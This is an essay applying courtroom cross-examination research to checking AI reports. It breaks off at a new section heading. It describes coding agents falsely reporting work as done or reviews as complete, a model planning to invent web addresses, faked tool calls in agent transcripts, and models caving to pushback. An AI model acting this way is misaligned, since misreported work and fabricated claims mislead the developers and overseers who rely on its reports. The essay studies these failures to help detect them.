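# What courtroom cross-examination suggests for questioning AI systems

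## How courts test a witness, and how an AI witness differs

Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness by the side that did not call them. Anglo-American trial courts use it to help a judge or jury decide how far to believe testimony, and for the same reason they put witnesses under oath, keep them apart and compare their earlier statements. People who use AI systems now have to decide how far to believe a system, because much of what they know about its work comes from its own account.

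*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, was working on a pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code). The agent merged the changes, got 225 tests to pass, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the result to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the pull request had not changed. The developer began asking questions because the page still showed conflicts.

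The report was wrong even though the edits and the passing tests were real. The researchers checked 435 work reports by coding agents against the underlying records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The developer who reads "Done" has to decide whether to believe an *AI report*, meaning anything a model asserts that someone might rely on.

### What happens when a witness testifies

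In an American trial, the party that calls a witness asks the first questions, in what is called direct examination. Under Rule 611 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024), the lawyer should mostly avoid leading questions at this stage, meaning questions that suggest their own answer ("You never opened that file, did you?"). The other side then cross-examines. It has to keep to the subjects of the direct examination and to matters that affect the witness's credibility, but it may ordinarily ask leading questions, which lets the lawyer have the witness commit to one small point at a time.

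Before testifying, a witness swears or affirms to tell the truth, and Rule 603 requires the oath or affirmation to be in a form designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience. John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise shaped American evidence law, thought the oath's purpose was to "add a stimulus to truthfulness" (quoted in *§ 18.02 Oath Requirement*). A witness who lies under oath can also be prosecuted for perjury.

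A written record preserves the answers, so a lawyer can compare today's testimony with what the witness said last year. Until recently, an earlier contradictory statement generally counted as proof of what it asserted only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, at a hearing or in a deposition. Otherwise, it was only a reason to doubt the witness. In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ordered an amendment that removes this requirement starting December 1, 2026.

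The fact-finder, usually a jury, decides what to believe, and the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *1.7 Credibility of Witnesses* tells jurors that they may believe all, part or none of a witness's testimony. They may consider the witness's chance to see or hear the events, memory, manner, interest in the outcome and bias, and whether other evidence contradicts the testimony. For a report by an AI, the fact-finder is whoever must act on it, such as a developer, an auditor or another model that grades the work.

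Wigmore called cross-examination "beyond doubt the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The committee that drafted the federal rules was less sure. In its note, reprinted in *Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013), the committee quoted Wigmore, conceded that not everyone would agree with him, and referred to the "belief, or perhaps hope" that cross-examination exposes error. Experiments can test whether that hope is justified for human witnesses.

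### The machinery behind a model's answer

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions. In training, developers adjust those values, first so that the model predicts existing text well, and later so that it is more likely to produce answers that a grader scores highly. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. After training, the values normally stay fixed, even during conversations. The text available to the model during a conversation is called its *context*. It includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the output of any commands the model has run.

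The model writes its answer piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers even when nothing else changes. Many models also write out reasoning before the answer, called a *chain of thought*. As it computes, the model also produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which anyone with access to the model's internals can record. These may carry information that never appears in the text.

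### Four ways testimony goes wrong

Evidence scholars trace false testimony to four sources: faulty perception, faulty memory, unclear wording and insincerity. Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, grouped them by the two inferences a listener makes. The listener first infers what the witness believes from what the witness says, and this can go wrong if the witness is unclear or insincere. The listener then infers what happened from that belief, and this can go wrong if the witness misperceived or misremembered the event. Roth (2017), in *Machine Testimony*, adapted the scheme to machines by replacing the witness's belief with the result of the machine's process. Roth was writing mainly about tools such as breath-alcohol testers and DNA software, but the scheme fits a language model reasonably well, though memory is an awkward fit.

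**Perception.** The *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, an early memorandum by the Advisory Committee on Evidence, which drafted the federal rules, covers whether the witness perceived the event at all and whether the resulting knowledge was "accurate and full". An agent perceives only what enters its context. In one case collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It saw that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and it announced "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.

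Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks with planted defects. The agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to spot it had entered the context, compared with 1.8% when any of those lines were missing. They left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and in about half of those runs they still claimed a complete review. Rule 602 lets an ordinary witness testify only to matters within their personal knowledge, so a person who had never opened a file could not testify to its contents.

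**Memory.** A language model has the text of its context word for word, but a long job may run over several sessions, and each new session starts with a fresh context and any notes the last one left. Roth's statement that machines do not suffer memory loss is therefore fair for a breath tester, but not for a language model working across sessions. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added four to-do items to an existing six and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. A status file in the project also contained the wrong figure. A later session that read the file would have taken the total to be 14, and could not have detected the miscount from the file alone.

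**Wording.** Another agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which normally means more entries load as the user scrolls down, but the list had a "Load more" button. The agent may have been using the phrase loosely. "Done" in the opening example was also ambiguous, since the upload was done but the delivery was not. The natural remedy is a follow-up question, such as "Done in which repository?"

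**Insincerity** means that the witness says something while believing it false. The drafters doubted that this was a separate danger and treated it as an aspect of the other three. Roth argued that a machine can pose this danger without having feelings or a bad character. People can build a device to give false readings, as Volkswagen engineers did with software that misreported diesel emissions during tests. A system that learns may also start to produce falsehoods because they help it reach a goal.

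In an early example from a language model, reported in Futurism's *Scheming AI*, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote in its chain of thought that it could not retrieve real web addresses, then proposed writing plausible ones. This is much stronger evidence than a mismatch between report and fact. Usually the mismatch is the only evidence, so Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent. An agent that wrongly says it read every file may have lost track of which files it opened, or it may have learned in training that reviews end with such a sentence. It may also have the information that the sentence is false and write it anyway, which would be a *knowing falsehood*.

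### Three kinds of AI report, and what could confirm them

An examiner can test an AI's report about the world without knowing anything about the model, by checking the thing itself or another source. In one case collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent explained some missing output by stating that a tool called Fractor prints no closing message in a trial run. The user disproved this by pasting in the output of a trial run that contained the message.

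Other reports are about the model's own actions, such as which files it read, which tests it ran and where it sent the result. These reports are often wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures in delegated work, lists 679 cases of misreported actions (10.3% of the total), compared with 213 in which the agent misdescribed its working environment and 52 in which it misrepresented the sources it cited.

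The obvious check is the log that the surrounding software keeps of every command and its output. Smyth and colleagues relied on this log and generously counted a file as touched if a single line unique to it had reached the agent's context. But logs can be incomplete. Yang and colleagues started with 395 disputed claims that the agents themselves had conceded were wrong or unsupported, and could not classify the error in 56 of them because the records did not adequately establish the state of the work. Logs can also be false. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

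The model's reports about its own motives or beliefs are the hardest to confirm. If the developer asks the agent why it used the main repository, the logs won't contain the answer. The chain of thought and the activations may help, although researchers have found that a chain of thought can leave out what drove an answer. An examiner can also remove the suspected reason from the context and see whether the model still does the same thing. All of this evidence is indirect. Courts have the same difficulty with people, which is why Tribe described the listener's first step as a "trip" into the witness's head.

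### Reset, copied, trained

Roth later argued, in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, that the rules give litigants too few ways to challenge sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, including machines. A language model is unusual among these sources because it can answer the questions a lawyer would ask a witness. But the situation in which it answers differs from a human witness's in three ways.

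*An examiner can reset the witness.* A human witness remembers earlier questions, and by the second day of testimony has a fair idea of where the lawyer is heading. With a model, the examiner can return to a saved point in the conversation and ask again, and the new context contains no trace of the first attempt. The examiner can therefore ask fifty versions of a question without warning the witness. The examiner can also change one fact in the context before restarting, which is called a *replay*. However, resetting weakens some courtroom pressures. The federal rules' drafters counted "the possibility of public disgrace" among the things that keep a live witness honest, and it is unclear what that means for a model whose record of the hearing disappears with the context.

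*An examiner can question many copies of an AI witness.* Rule 615 requires a court, if a party asks, to keep witnesses out of the room while others testify, so that they cannot match their stories. An examiner can easily meet this condition with an AI by running one model several times, each with its own context. But the copies are not independent witnesses, because they all have the same trained values. An error from training can appear in every copy, so a hundred matching answers may all repeat the same mistake.

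Copies of an AI system make it possible to test the process that produces its answers. Vanderbilt University's *How to cross examine a machine in court* (2019) describes a similar argument about forensic laboratories by the evidence scholars Cheng and Nunn. They argue that because a lab treats every sample alike, questioning the individual analyst reveals little, and the lab's general procedures need scrutiny instead.

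*A developer can train the witness on the examination.* A lawyer may spend some days preparing a witness, but a developer can put the examiner's questions into the training process, score the answers and adjust the model thousands of times. A grader who can see what happened may reward accuracy, but one who sees only the final answer may reward whatever sounds convincing, which is *coaching* in the bad sense. Smyth and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that something like this explains the false claims of complete reviews, since a model may score lower for admitting a gap than for claiming to have covered everything. They point out that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful.

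### How much an answer should count

Under Rule 401, even weak evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. The *likelihood ratio* measures that tendency. For an AI report, it is the probability of seeing the evidence if the report is false, divided by the probability of seeing it if the report is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless. The odds that the report is false after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the ratio.

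As a hypothetical example, suppose an examiner asks follow-up questions about 100 of a model's reports, 20 of which are false. The model contradicts itself on 60% of the false reports and 15% of the true ones, so the likelihood ratio of a contradiction is 60 divided by 15, or 4. A contradiction therefore raises the odds that a report is false from 1:4 to 1:1. In counts, 12 of the 20 false reports and 12 of the 80 true ones produce a contradiction. If only 20 in 1,000 reports are false, the ratio is still 4, but 12 false reports and 147 true ones produce a contradiction, so about 92% of the reports with contradictions are true.

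In a footnote, Tribe anticipated that a strict behaviourist might want to treat all testimony this way, ignoring the witness's beliefs and asking only how often statements of a given kind turn out to be true. Tribe replied that facts about the witness, such as eyesight or a tendency to lie, would still affect those frequencies. A model's training is another such fact. If coaching cut the rate of contradictions on false reports from 60% to 15%, the same as the rate on true reports, the ratio between the two rates would fall from 4 to 1, and the examiner could no longer learn anything from a contradiction.

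## What experiments show about cross-examining people

The contradiction rates in that example were hypothetical, but psychologists have measured real ones for human witnesses by staging an event, questioning people about it and counting the answers that change. If cross-examination works as Wigmore believed, false answers should change much more often than true ones. Courts rely on this, and in *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981) the U.S. Supreme Court cited Wigmore when it held that cross-examination was enough to test an eyewitness's identification.

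### Honest witnesses under pressure

*Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews a series of such experiments with children. In one from 2003, Zajac and Hayne took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what they remembered, then asked four yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had tried on handcuffs. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of the interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether or not they were true. The challenges came mostly from court transcripts. A typical one was "I think someone just told you to say that."

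Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, so a change was little or no evidence of whether the original answer was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Their accuracy ended up no better than chance. Children aged 9 and 10 did better in a 2006 repeat of the experiment, changing wrong answers more often than right ones, but they still changed 43% of the right ones.

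The children apparently still remembered the trip and had given in to the questioner. To check whether they had forgotten it or grown confused after several interviews, O'Neill and Zajac asked some children the original questions a second time instead of cross-examining them. These children also became less accurate, but the drop was several times larger among those who were cross-examined. In another experiment, an adult who had been on the trip asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and accuracy returned to its earlier level.

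Adults also change their answers under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft and took their accounts. About four weeks later, the students were cross-examined by a trainee barrister who knew that changing their answers on four points would help a fictitious client. Of the students, 73% changed at least one of the four answers, though nobody changed all of them, and accuracy fell by 26%. They changed right answers as well as wrong ones. Because the barrister cross-examined everyone, the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from the questioning rather than from four weeks of forgetting.

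Later online experiments had more encouraging results. In one, 151 adults watched a slideshow of a woman stealing from a university department and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about it. Three to five days later, they answered a mix of plain and cross-examination-style questions. They changed 53.1% of their wrong answers and 31.9% of their right ones, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. But because roughly three-quarters of the original answers were right, participants turned 724 right answers into wrong ones and only 369 wrong answers into right ones.

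Much of the damage in that experiment came from questions containing "not", such as "Is it not right that the lockers [...] were blue?" People probably remembered the lockers but were unsure whether to answer yes or no. Leading questions did no measurable harm. In a follow-up with 352 adults, people who had correctly rejected a leading question then read that most people had answered differently, and they backed down only 13 times out of 255. These participants read the questions on a screen, a few days after the event. A barrister who wants a particular answer is probably harder to resist. *Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children* cites studies of court transcripts from countries including Australia and the United States, which found that lawyers rely heavily on leading, repeated and complex questions even when the witness is a child.

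### Coached witnesses

Wigmore's claim was also about liars, and the evidence on that part is more favorable. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, staged an event for 149 children in kindergarten and third grade. They coached one group to report a misdeed the children had not seen, and another to deny one they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and received no coaching.

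Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. In the second, cross-examination was better at getting the truth from them than repeating the original questions, as Wigmore would have predicted. But it also led children in the uncoached group to take back true allegations.

These two effects can cancel out. In an experiment reported in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016), parents coached half of the children to say falsely that two activities had taken place during a session of computer games. For the other half, the activities had taken place. The researchers then questioned the 56 children who reported both activities. Under cross-examination, the liars became more accurate and the truth-tellers correspondingly less accurate, so the children's responses did not show who had been lying. Neutral questions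 did not help either, because both groups mostly stuck to what they had said before.

Cross-examination can get a liar to retract, but people also retract true statements under pressure, so a retraction is weak evidence that someone lied. Language models do the same, abandoning correct answers when a user pushes back. If an agent concedes under questioning that it never ran the tests, the developer still needs to check the log to see whether it did.

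### Contradictions

A lawyer who can't get a witness to retract a statement may settle for a contradiction. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013) quotes a trial manual's advice to look for a true inconsistency in the other side's evidence, or to "manufacture one". The paper also cites a survey in which 82% of police officers, 72% of prosecutors and 74% of judges expected truthful accounts to be more consistent than lies.

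When honest witnesses are inconsistent, some types of inconsistency are stronger signs of error than others. In an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, people saw an event and described it in two interviews. When a witness gave the same answer both times, it was right 95% of the time. Contradictory answers were right 49% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%, since at most one of two contradictory answers can be right. Details mentioned only in the first interview were 93% accurate, and details mentioned only in the second were 87% accurate. A lawyer who attacks a witness for adding something new in court ("You never told the police that") is usually attacking a correct statement. CREST's *When does inconsistency matter?*, a guide for interviewers, also warns that only some kinds of inconsistency point to a memory error.

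There is little evidence for the argument, often made by lawyers, that a witness who is wrong about one thing is unreliable about everything. Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, interviewed witnesses to a filmed robbery twice, two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variation in the witnesses' overall accuracy. Accuracy about one part of the event, such as the robber's appearance, also did not predict accuracy about another, such as what the bystanders did. Fisher and colleagues infer that people process the parts of a complex event almost independently, so a contradiction should count against the statement concerned and hardly at all against the rest.

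Assuming the same of an AI report would be risky, because one failure, such as a file that never entered the context, can make a dozen claims unreliable.

### Why liars can be more consistent

In 1999 the psychologists Granhag and Strömwall proposed that liars and truth-tellers approach a second interview differently. Liars believe that changes look suspicious, so they try to remember and repeat what they said last time. An honest witness tries to recall the event itself. Because human memory rebuilds an event each time, the second account may drop some details and add others. On this view, a very consistent story can be a sign of lying.

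Liars seem to prepare more than truth-tellers. Fisher and colleagues describe an experiment in which people waited five minutes for an interview in a room with a book of cartoons. Those about to lie looked at fewer cartoons than those about to tell the truth, and were more likely to say they had rehearsed.

Preparation can help liars keep their stories consistent. In an experiment by Wagenaar and Dalderop (1994), six pairs of people visited a zoo and six other pairs invented a visit. When interviewers questioned each person alone, members of the lying pairs agreed with each other more than members of the honest pairs did. In ordinary interviews, most studies have found that adult liars are at least as consistent as truth-tellers. Across experiments that counted consistent details, truth-tellers were anywhere from half to twice as likely as liars to be consistent.

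Contradictions were more informative in some of these experiments, with likelihood ratios between 4 and 8.4. But those figures came either from automated question-and-answer tasks or from interviews that made lying harder by requiring people to describe a route in reverse order.

A language model can reread its earlier answers while they remain in its context, so it can repeat them without rehearsal, whether they are true or false. When its answers vary, the cause may be that it samples words randomly, not that it has reconsidered the facts. The human pattern, in which liars stick to their answers and truthful people change theirs, is therefore a poor guide to AI systems.

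### Demeanour

Jurors can also watch how the witness behaves. In studies reviewed by Bond and DePaulo (2006), people who judged truths and lies without a polygraph or other aid were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they were equally accurate on truths and lies, a judgment of "lying" had a likelihood ratio of 54 to 46, or about 1.2. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 reports were false, such a judgment would raise the chance that a report was false from 20% to about 23%.

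Training people to notice signs of lying has helped little, apparently because the signs are faint. Researchers have therefore designed interviews that make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently. Two of their techniques have worked clearly better than passively observing people.

### Unexpected questions

The first technique is to ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for. In a 2009 experiment by Vrij and colleagues, some pairs of people had lunch together at a restaurant, while others only made up a story about doing so. Interviewers questioned each person separately. When they asked what the pair had done in the restaurant, the liars' answers matched as well as the truth-tellers' did. But when they asked unexpected questions, such as who had finished eating first, the lying pairs contradicted each other significantly more. Each liar had to invent an answer on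 the spot, while the honest pairs could remember the same meal.

The technique also works on a single witness if the examiner asks for the second answer in a different form. Leins, Fisher and Vrij (2012) interviewed people twice about a room where they had done some tasks or were only pretending to have done them. Some described the room in words both times or drew it both times, and others switched between the two. The truth-tellers stayed highly consistent either way. The liars were much less consistent when they had to switch, presumably because they had memorised a story and had no experience of the room to rely on.

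However, unexpected questions have only small to medium effects on consistency. They also have to be about something an honest witness would have noticed. A person who really ate the lunch may not know who finished first, and if they guess under pressure, they may contradict an equally honest companion.

### Strategic use of evidence

The second technique, *strategic use of evidence*, requires the examiner to know something without the witness realizing it. The examiner holds this information back until the witness has committed to an account.

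Hartwig and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 with a mock theft. Guilty participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video store, and innocent participants moved the same briefcase while looking for a film, so both groups could have left fingerprints on it. If the interviewer opens with the fingerprints, a thief can make up an innocent reason for touching the briefcase. When interviewers disclosed the evidence early, the liars' accounts fit it as well as the truth-tellers' did. When they disclosed it late, the liars contradicted it significantly more.

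Before disclosing the evidence, the interviewer also has to ask about possible innocent explanations, so that the suspect can't produce one afterwards. In a later version of the technique, the interviewer reveals the evidence in steps, perhaps beginning with "we have information that you were in the area" and ending with video of the suspect entering the building. If a liar adjusts the story at each step, the interviewer has a record of the changes.

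In a 2006 experiment, Hartwig and colleagues trained 41 police recruits in the technique and left another 41 untrained. The trained recruits correctly judged whether a suspect was lying 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others.

Researchers usually report the effect as a *standardised mean difference*, which is the gap between the average scores of liars and truth-tellers divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The differences in consistency were between 0.5 and 0.8 when interviewers disclosed the evidence late, and above 0.8 when they disclosed it in steps. Even a large difference leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the standardised difference is 0.8, an examiner who draws a line halfway between the two averages will classify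 about 66% of people correctly.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. In a mock theft from a bookshop, liars who were told the evidence step by step contradicted it little more than liars who were told it at the start. The gap between liars and truth-tellers was large mainly because the truth-tellers' accounts fitted the evidence unusually well. That is useful for clearing innocent people, but in theory the method works by leading liars to contradict the evidence. In addition, most participants in this research were students who lied about trivial thefts at the experimenter's request, with little at stake. They may have treated the interview as a game, and it is hard to know how far the results apply to a frightened suspect or a practised fraudster.

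The technique also conflicts with the advice to ask open questions ("Tell me what happened"), which tend to get the most accurate accounts from honest witnesses. Hartwig and colleagues compared question types in 2011 and found that closed questions were better at exposing conflicts between a liar's account and the evidence, since a liar can answer an open question without mentioning the awkward part. An examiner who wants both benefits could start with open questions and then narrow them.

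Strategic use of evidence seems well suited to checking an AI's reports about its own actions. A developer could keep the command log out of the model's context, ask the model which files it had read, and then compare the answer with the log. The technique is much less useful for checking reports about motives, because the examiner usually has no independent evidence to withhold.

### What the experiments leave out

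A lawyer cross-examines for the benefit of a judge or jury, so defenders of cross-examination can object that most of these experiments are wrong to score only the witness's answers. Jurors who watch a lawyer wear a child down may give the child's retraction little weight. They may also lose confidence in a witness who never changes an answer, sometimes with good reason.

*Individual versus group decision making* found that mock jurors were better at telling strong scientific testimony from weak when cross-examination pointed out the flaws in the weak study. Cross-examination helped partly by making the jurors' deliberations more productive, which may explain why some earlier experiments without deliberation found no benefit.

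Cross-examination looks less promising with eyewitnesses. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* lists three conditions for it to protect against their mistakes. The lawyer must know what causes eyewitness errors, the jurors must know this too, and the jurors must be able to apply that knowledge to the case. The review concludes that lawyers and jurors often don't meet these conditions. Someone reading a transcript of an AI's answers has the same problem if they don't know how such systems tend to fail.

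The prospect of cross-examination may also keep some false or weak testimony out of court, because a person who expects hostile questions may decide not to lie, and a lawyer may decide not to call a shaky witness. The experiments on lying can't detect this effect, because the experimenter decides who will lie. They also can't reproduce the seriousness of a trial, which Zajac and colleagues accept might protect witnesses from the errors that children make in the laboratory. But in transcripts of real trials, Zajac and others found that 75% of complainants aged 5 to 13 had changed at least one part of their testimony under cross-examination, although the transcripts can't show which version was true.

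A good cross-examiner finds out what the witness was in a position to know: how far away they were standing, how dark it was, and whether they saw the blow or only heard about it. The script in the police station experiments was designed to reverse the children's answers rather than to find this out. Crossman, Segovia and Miller came closer to real practice by letting experienced trial lawyers choose how to question 12 young children, months after an interviewer had repeatedly given the children false suggestions. Under cross-examination, many of the children who had come to believe the suggestions answered accurately, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

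Questions about the limits of a witness's knowledge can be useful even if the witness doesn't back down. Asking the coding agent that announced "All clean" which lines of the code checker's output it had read could have revealed that it had seen only some of them, even if it kept insisting that the code was clean. Asking "Are you sure?" would have invited it to repeat the claim or abandon it.

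## Follow-up questions and contradictions

Lawyers ask follow-up questions because a false claim has to fit a lot of other facts. A witness who falsely says they spent Tuesday evening at the cinema must also invent a film, a ticket and a way home when the lawyer asks about them. Each invention has to agree with the others and with anything the lawyer can check, so enough questions should expose a contradiction.

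The argument also applies when a language model is mistaken rather than lying. A model that is wrong about one fact may be right about related facts, and questions about those could expose the mistake.

### One model questions another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a procedure in which one language model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about one of the examinee's claims. It was tested on GPT-3, an early version of ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B. These models are all obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But the paper was the first to state the idea clearly for language models, and *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) credits it with bringing courtroom cross-examination to the problem.

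In the paper's main example, the examinee's claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. In the first stage, setup, the examiner receives the claim and writes questions to test it. Here the questions were who the Greek god of marriage was, what Zeus's wife was called, and whether Hera or other gods had anything to do with marriage. The examinee answered that the god of marriage was Hymenaeus and that Hera, the wife of Zeus, was the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family.

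The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. In this example, it asked about the role of Hymenaeus, and the examinee confirmed that he was the god of marriage. The examiner then gives a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and here it chose "incorrect". The decisive question was the examiner's first, which asked for the original fact again.

The researchers took 1,000 questions each from LAMA and PopQA (simple facts about people, places and things), TriviaQA (trivia) and Natural Questions (questions from real users). They measured *recall*, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected, and *precision*, the share of rejected claims that were false. When GPT-3 examined each of its own claims three times and the researchers took the majority verdict, recall was between 71% and 78% and precision between 79% and 83%.

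Simpler methods did worse. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure of a claim caught 18% to 23% of the false claims. Checking the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words caught 70% to 86%, but 39% to 61% of the claims rejected this way were true.

The paper also reports that performance dropped sharply without follow-up questions. On Natural Questions, a score that combines precision and recall fell from 78 to 68.3. However, the 78 came from three examinations and a vote. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, and on two of the other three collections it also came within a point of the score without follow-ups. Much of the apparent benefit of follow-ups may therefore have come from holding three examinations.

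### How much a failed examination counts

The paper doesn't give likelihood ratios, but we can calculate them from its figures. On LAMA, 79.8% of GPT-3's claims were true, so the odds that a claim was false were about 0.25 to 1. Among rejected claims, 80.7% were false, so the odds were about 4.2 to 1. Dividing 4.2 by 0.25 gives a likelihood ratio of about 17.

| Questions | Claims that were true | False claims rejected | Rejected claims that were false | True claims rejected | Likelihood ratio |
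|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 79.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% | 5% | 17 |
| TriviaQA | 74.2% | 72.1% | 83.1% | 5% | 14 |
| Natural Questions | 50.1% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 20% | 3.8 |
| PopQA | 43.9% | 71.4% | 82.2% | 20% | 3.6 |

Precision was about the same on all four collections, but a rejection was roughly four times stronger evidence on the first two. GPT-3 was less accurate on the other two, so it probably gave more wrong answers to follow-up questions even when the original claim was true. If so, a failed examination is weaker evidence in fields where the model is less accurate, which is where an examiner most needs good evidence. Passing was not very reassuring there either, since about 22% of the claims that passed on Natural Questions were false.

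These ratios cover more than contradictions. The examiner gave no clear verdict in 9% to 15% of cases, and the researchers counted those as rejections.

The researchers also asked the models to make up false answers. With a majority vote, the examiner rejected between 76% and 99% of them. But some of these answers were absurd (one placed Fontenay in Antarctica), and the researchers don't describe telling the examinee to defend its story. A model trying to keep up a lie could be much harder to catch.

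### False answers that agree with one another

The researchers read examinations in which the examiner had accepted a false claim. In about 80% of them, the examinee had supported the claim with false answers. In one case, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (corners). When the examiner asked how many vertices an octahedron has, the examinee repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each. Those numbers are correct for a cube, but an octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. The examinee was consistently describing the wrong solid, so asking about the number of edges might not have exposed the mistake.

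In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such stable mistakes are. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled 15 more answers to each, and called the mistake *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the first. Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent mistakes but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The researchers didn't test today's leading models, so the trend may not extend to them.

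The researchers then tested a detector that measures how much the meaning of the sampled answers varies. They measured how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent mistakes but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This is expected, since the researchers had selected those mistakes for not varying, but it means that asking more questions of the same kind won't help. Asking a different model might, because a second model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where the first made a self-consistent one.

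Another way to avoid simple repetition is to work backwards. *CHORD* (2026) describes InterrogateLLM, a method that gives a model only the answer and asks it to reconstruct the question. If the reconstructed question differs a lot from the original, the answer is suspect.

### Interrogating an invented person

*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) extended cross-examination to a whole life story. It tested *persona agents*, language models that play a particular person, often as a cheap substitute for human research participants. Its method comes from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, who exposed false identities by asking suspects connected questions about their lives, confronting them with outside facts, and making them tell the same story again.

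An interrogation starts with ten basic questions about topics such as age, work and family. The examiner bases each of the next 40 questions on earlier answers. If the persona claims to be a professor at Berkeley, the examiner might ask for the code of a course it taught last semester, search the web for that course, and ask whether the result is the one it meant. At the end, the examiner repeats the ten basic questions.

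The researchers questioned 63 real people and ten personas from each of eight systems. No system matched the people overall, but contradictions were not the main reason. A judge model found that the people contradicted an earlier answer in about 6% of their turns. For five of the eight systems, the rate was 2% to 4%, even though the personas had no real lives to remember.

Evasion separated people from the AI systems better than contradictions did. People gave a substantive answer 86% of the time, more than any of the AI systems. One system, Consistent LLM, rarely contradicted itself but gave a substantive answer only 20% of the time. The researchers therefore combined consistency and the rate of substantive answers into one score that is low if either is low, so a persona can't score well by evading questions. Examiners checking an agent's work should also count the questions it doesn't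 answer.

Some contradictions appeared only when the examiner combined several answers. One persona named its spouse, said the spouse had died in 2004, and later said the marriage certificate was dated 2018. Comparing only the last two answers would not have revealed the contradiction, because the dates conflict only once it is clear that both concern the same marriage.

### Contradictions without a lie

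When a human witness gives two different answers, the lawyer can ask what changed. A model may give two different answers even when nothing has changed, because of the random sampling described earlier. For example, a model that assigns 80% probability to the right answer will still give a wrong one about a fifth of the time.

Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem, because a model's answer also depends on how the question is put. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in different forms, for example with the options in a different order. They took the option that the model rated most probable, so chance played no part. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, overall accuracy barely changed, but models gave different answers to more than half of the questions when the form changed.

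One test question describes a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different treatments when the order of the options changed. A version with further training chose tetracycline every time, although tetracycline carries known risks in pregnancy. An examiner looking for inconsistency would have distrusted the first model and trusted the second, even though the second was wrong every time on this question. The researchers found that existing error detectors have the same weakness because they mostly measure consistency.

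Lawyers who ask models to interpret contracts can also get contradictory answers. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein show that small changes to the prompt, the settings or the model can reverse the answer to a legal question. They compare relying on a single result to surveying one consumer with questions made up on the spot.

Asking more questions also makes an accidental contradiction more likely. Suppose each follow-up question has a 15% chance of producing a contradiction if the report is false and a 3% chance if it is true, and that the questions are independent. A contradiction on a single question then has a likelihood ratio of 5. After ten questions, 80% of false reports and 26% of true ones have produced at least one contradiction, so the ratio for at least one contradiction is only about 3. Requiring two contradictions raises the ratio to about 13 but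 catches only 46% of false reports. It is therefore better to count contradictions, and note how many questions it took to get them, than to treat the first one as proof.

### Giving up a correct answer

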